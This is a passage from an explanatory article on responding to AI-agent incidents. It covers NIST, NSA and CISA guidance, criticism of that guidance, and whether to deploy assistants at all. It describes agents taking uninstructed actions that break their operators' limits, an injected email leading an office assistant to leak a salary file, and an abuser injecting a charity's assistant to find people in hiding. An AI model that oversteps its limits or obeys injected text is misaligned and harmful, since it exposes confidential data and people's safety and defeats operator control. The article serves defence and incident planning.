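Monitoring of this kind is still immature. NIST (2026) reviewed it in March, after three workshops and a literature survey, and found repeated calls for more guidance on monitoring deployed AI systems.

### Responding to an incident

Participants in a NIST workshop in May 2026 pointed out that disconnecting a hacked computer, the usual first response, may not stop an agent, because the agent can act through several connected services. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, they also warned that ordinary monitoring of networks, computers and accounts may miss prompt injection. They discussed revoking an agent's credentials and containing it according to what it is authorised to do.

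The company needs to be able to cancel the office assistant's access without locking the manager out of her own account, which requires giving the assistant its own credentials. After cancelling access, the security staff should find every other assistant that read the stranger's email, remove the email and check any saved notes. They also need the original prompt, because a model may respond differently when they try to reproduce the incident.

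Saul recommends deciding in advance what the company can isolate without stopping its normal work, and what it would cost to do nothing. *AI-IRS*, from Japan's AI Safety Institute, gives another reason to prepare, warning that organisations unable to see how far an incident has spread may suspend far more of their systems than necessary.

### The guidance of October 2026

On 16 October 2026, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, voluntary guidance on incidents involving AI agents. It sets out ten practices in five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. It uses the term "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI, as MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* explains. The term doesn't imply that the agents are cleverer than people.

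The guidance is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. The agencies say it may also apply to those who deploy such agents, so a company that uses an AI office assistant is at most a secondary audience.

Its central concept is a control incident, in which an agent takes significant "uninstructed" actions that compromise the limits its operator has set. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor "any adversarial source" directed the agent to take it. According to a footnote, actions that result from prompt injection count as instructed, so the agencies don't treat them as the primary cause of a control incident.

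The salary theft would therefore fall outside the new definition, but it would still be a cybersecurity incident under the older one that the agencies quote, because it jeopardises the confidentiality of information without lawful authority. The distinction is reasonable, since an agent that breaks its limits by itself may need different training, whereas stopping the stranger's attack requires a control on the path from his email. But investigators may not know at first which kind of incident they have, and they can find out only if somebody has recorded what the agent read before it acted.

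Many of the practices would help against prompt injection anyway. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend limiting an agent's access to what its task requires, restricting its network connections to an approved list where possible, and building a way to stop it quickly. They also recommend giving agents clear instructions about the limits of a task, alongside technical controls. Before use, they want both people and AI systems to test the controls by attacking them, but AI systems should do this only where actions outside the test couldn't harm critical systems.

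The later practices in National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* deal with evidence and recovery. They include keeping logs that are hard to alter and retaining rejected tool calls where investigators need them. Before restarting an agent, an organisation should check that its strengthened controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying it. The manager's company could do this by running the stranger's email through a copy of the assistant that has no real data.

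TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, criticises NIST's guidance for leaving out prompt injection. It also says the recommended monitoring doesn't cover the accounts and access tokens an agent acts through. The second criticism points to a real gap for companies that use agents, although the guidance does mention managing credentials and revoking those an agent has accessed.

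NIST may fill part of the gap. Its 2 November bulletin, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), announces a report on the May workshop that covers attacks on AI systems as well as malfunctions. It also announces plans to update the agency's main guide to incident response. MeriTalk reports that NIST is considering one part on cybersecurity incidents involving AI and possibly another on misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. The salary theft would presumably belong in the first part.

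### Deciding not to deploy

For some systems, the last column of the table will contain a risk that nobody should accept. David C thinks a language model may be a poor choice for these systems. The clearest cases are systems where the worst result is severe and permanent, and any control strong enough to prevent it would also stop the system from doing its work.

A charity that helps people escape from violent partners might want an assistant to answer messages from the public using its case files, which include the addresses of people in hiding. A violent partner can write to the charity like anyone else. The assistant needs the files to answer questions about a case, but if it can open them, one successful injection could get someone killed. The charity should keep the files away from the assistant and have its staff answer those questions. It could still use a language model to give general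 advice from published leaflets.

A serious counterargument is that refusing to deploy also has costs. Suppose an office assistant saves 200 managers half an hour each on 220 working days a year. That is 22,000 hours, worth £880,000 at £40 an hour. If a leak would cost the company £2 million, the assistant pays for itself unless the chance of a leak is above 44% a year. Refusing also carries risk, because staff without an approved assistant may paste confidential mail into one of their own, where the company has no controls.

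Steve Wilson, chief AI officer at the security company Exabeam, compares agents to people inside an organisation who can be manipulated. He recommends monitoring and containing the agents because he expects them to remain unpredictable for years (Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks*).

The argument is strong for a system whose failures are limited and mostly affect the organisation that benefits from it. It is weaker for the salary file, because the company gets the saved hours while its employees lose their privacy if the file leaks. The calculation also combines all the assistant's features. Suppose sending mail without approval accounts for only five of the 30 minutes saved but nearly all the risk of a leak. That feature is worth about £147,000 a year, so it isn't worth having if it adds more than about a 7% annual chance of a £2 million leak. The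 company can't show that the added chance is below 7% when its estimates could run from 2% to 93%. It can leave that feature out and keep the summaries, which provide most of the benefit.
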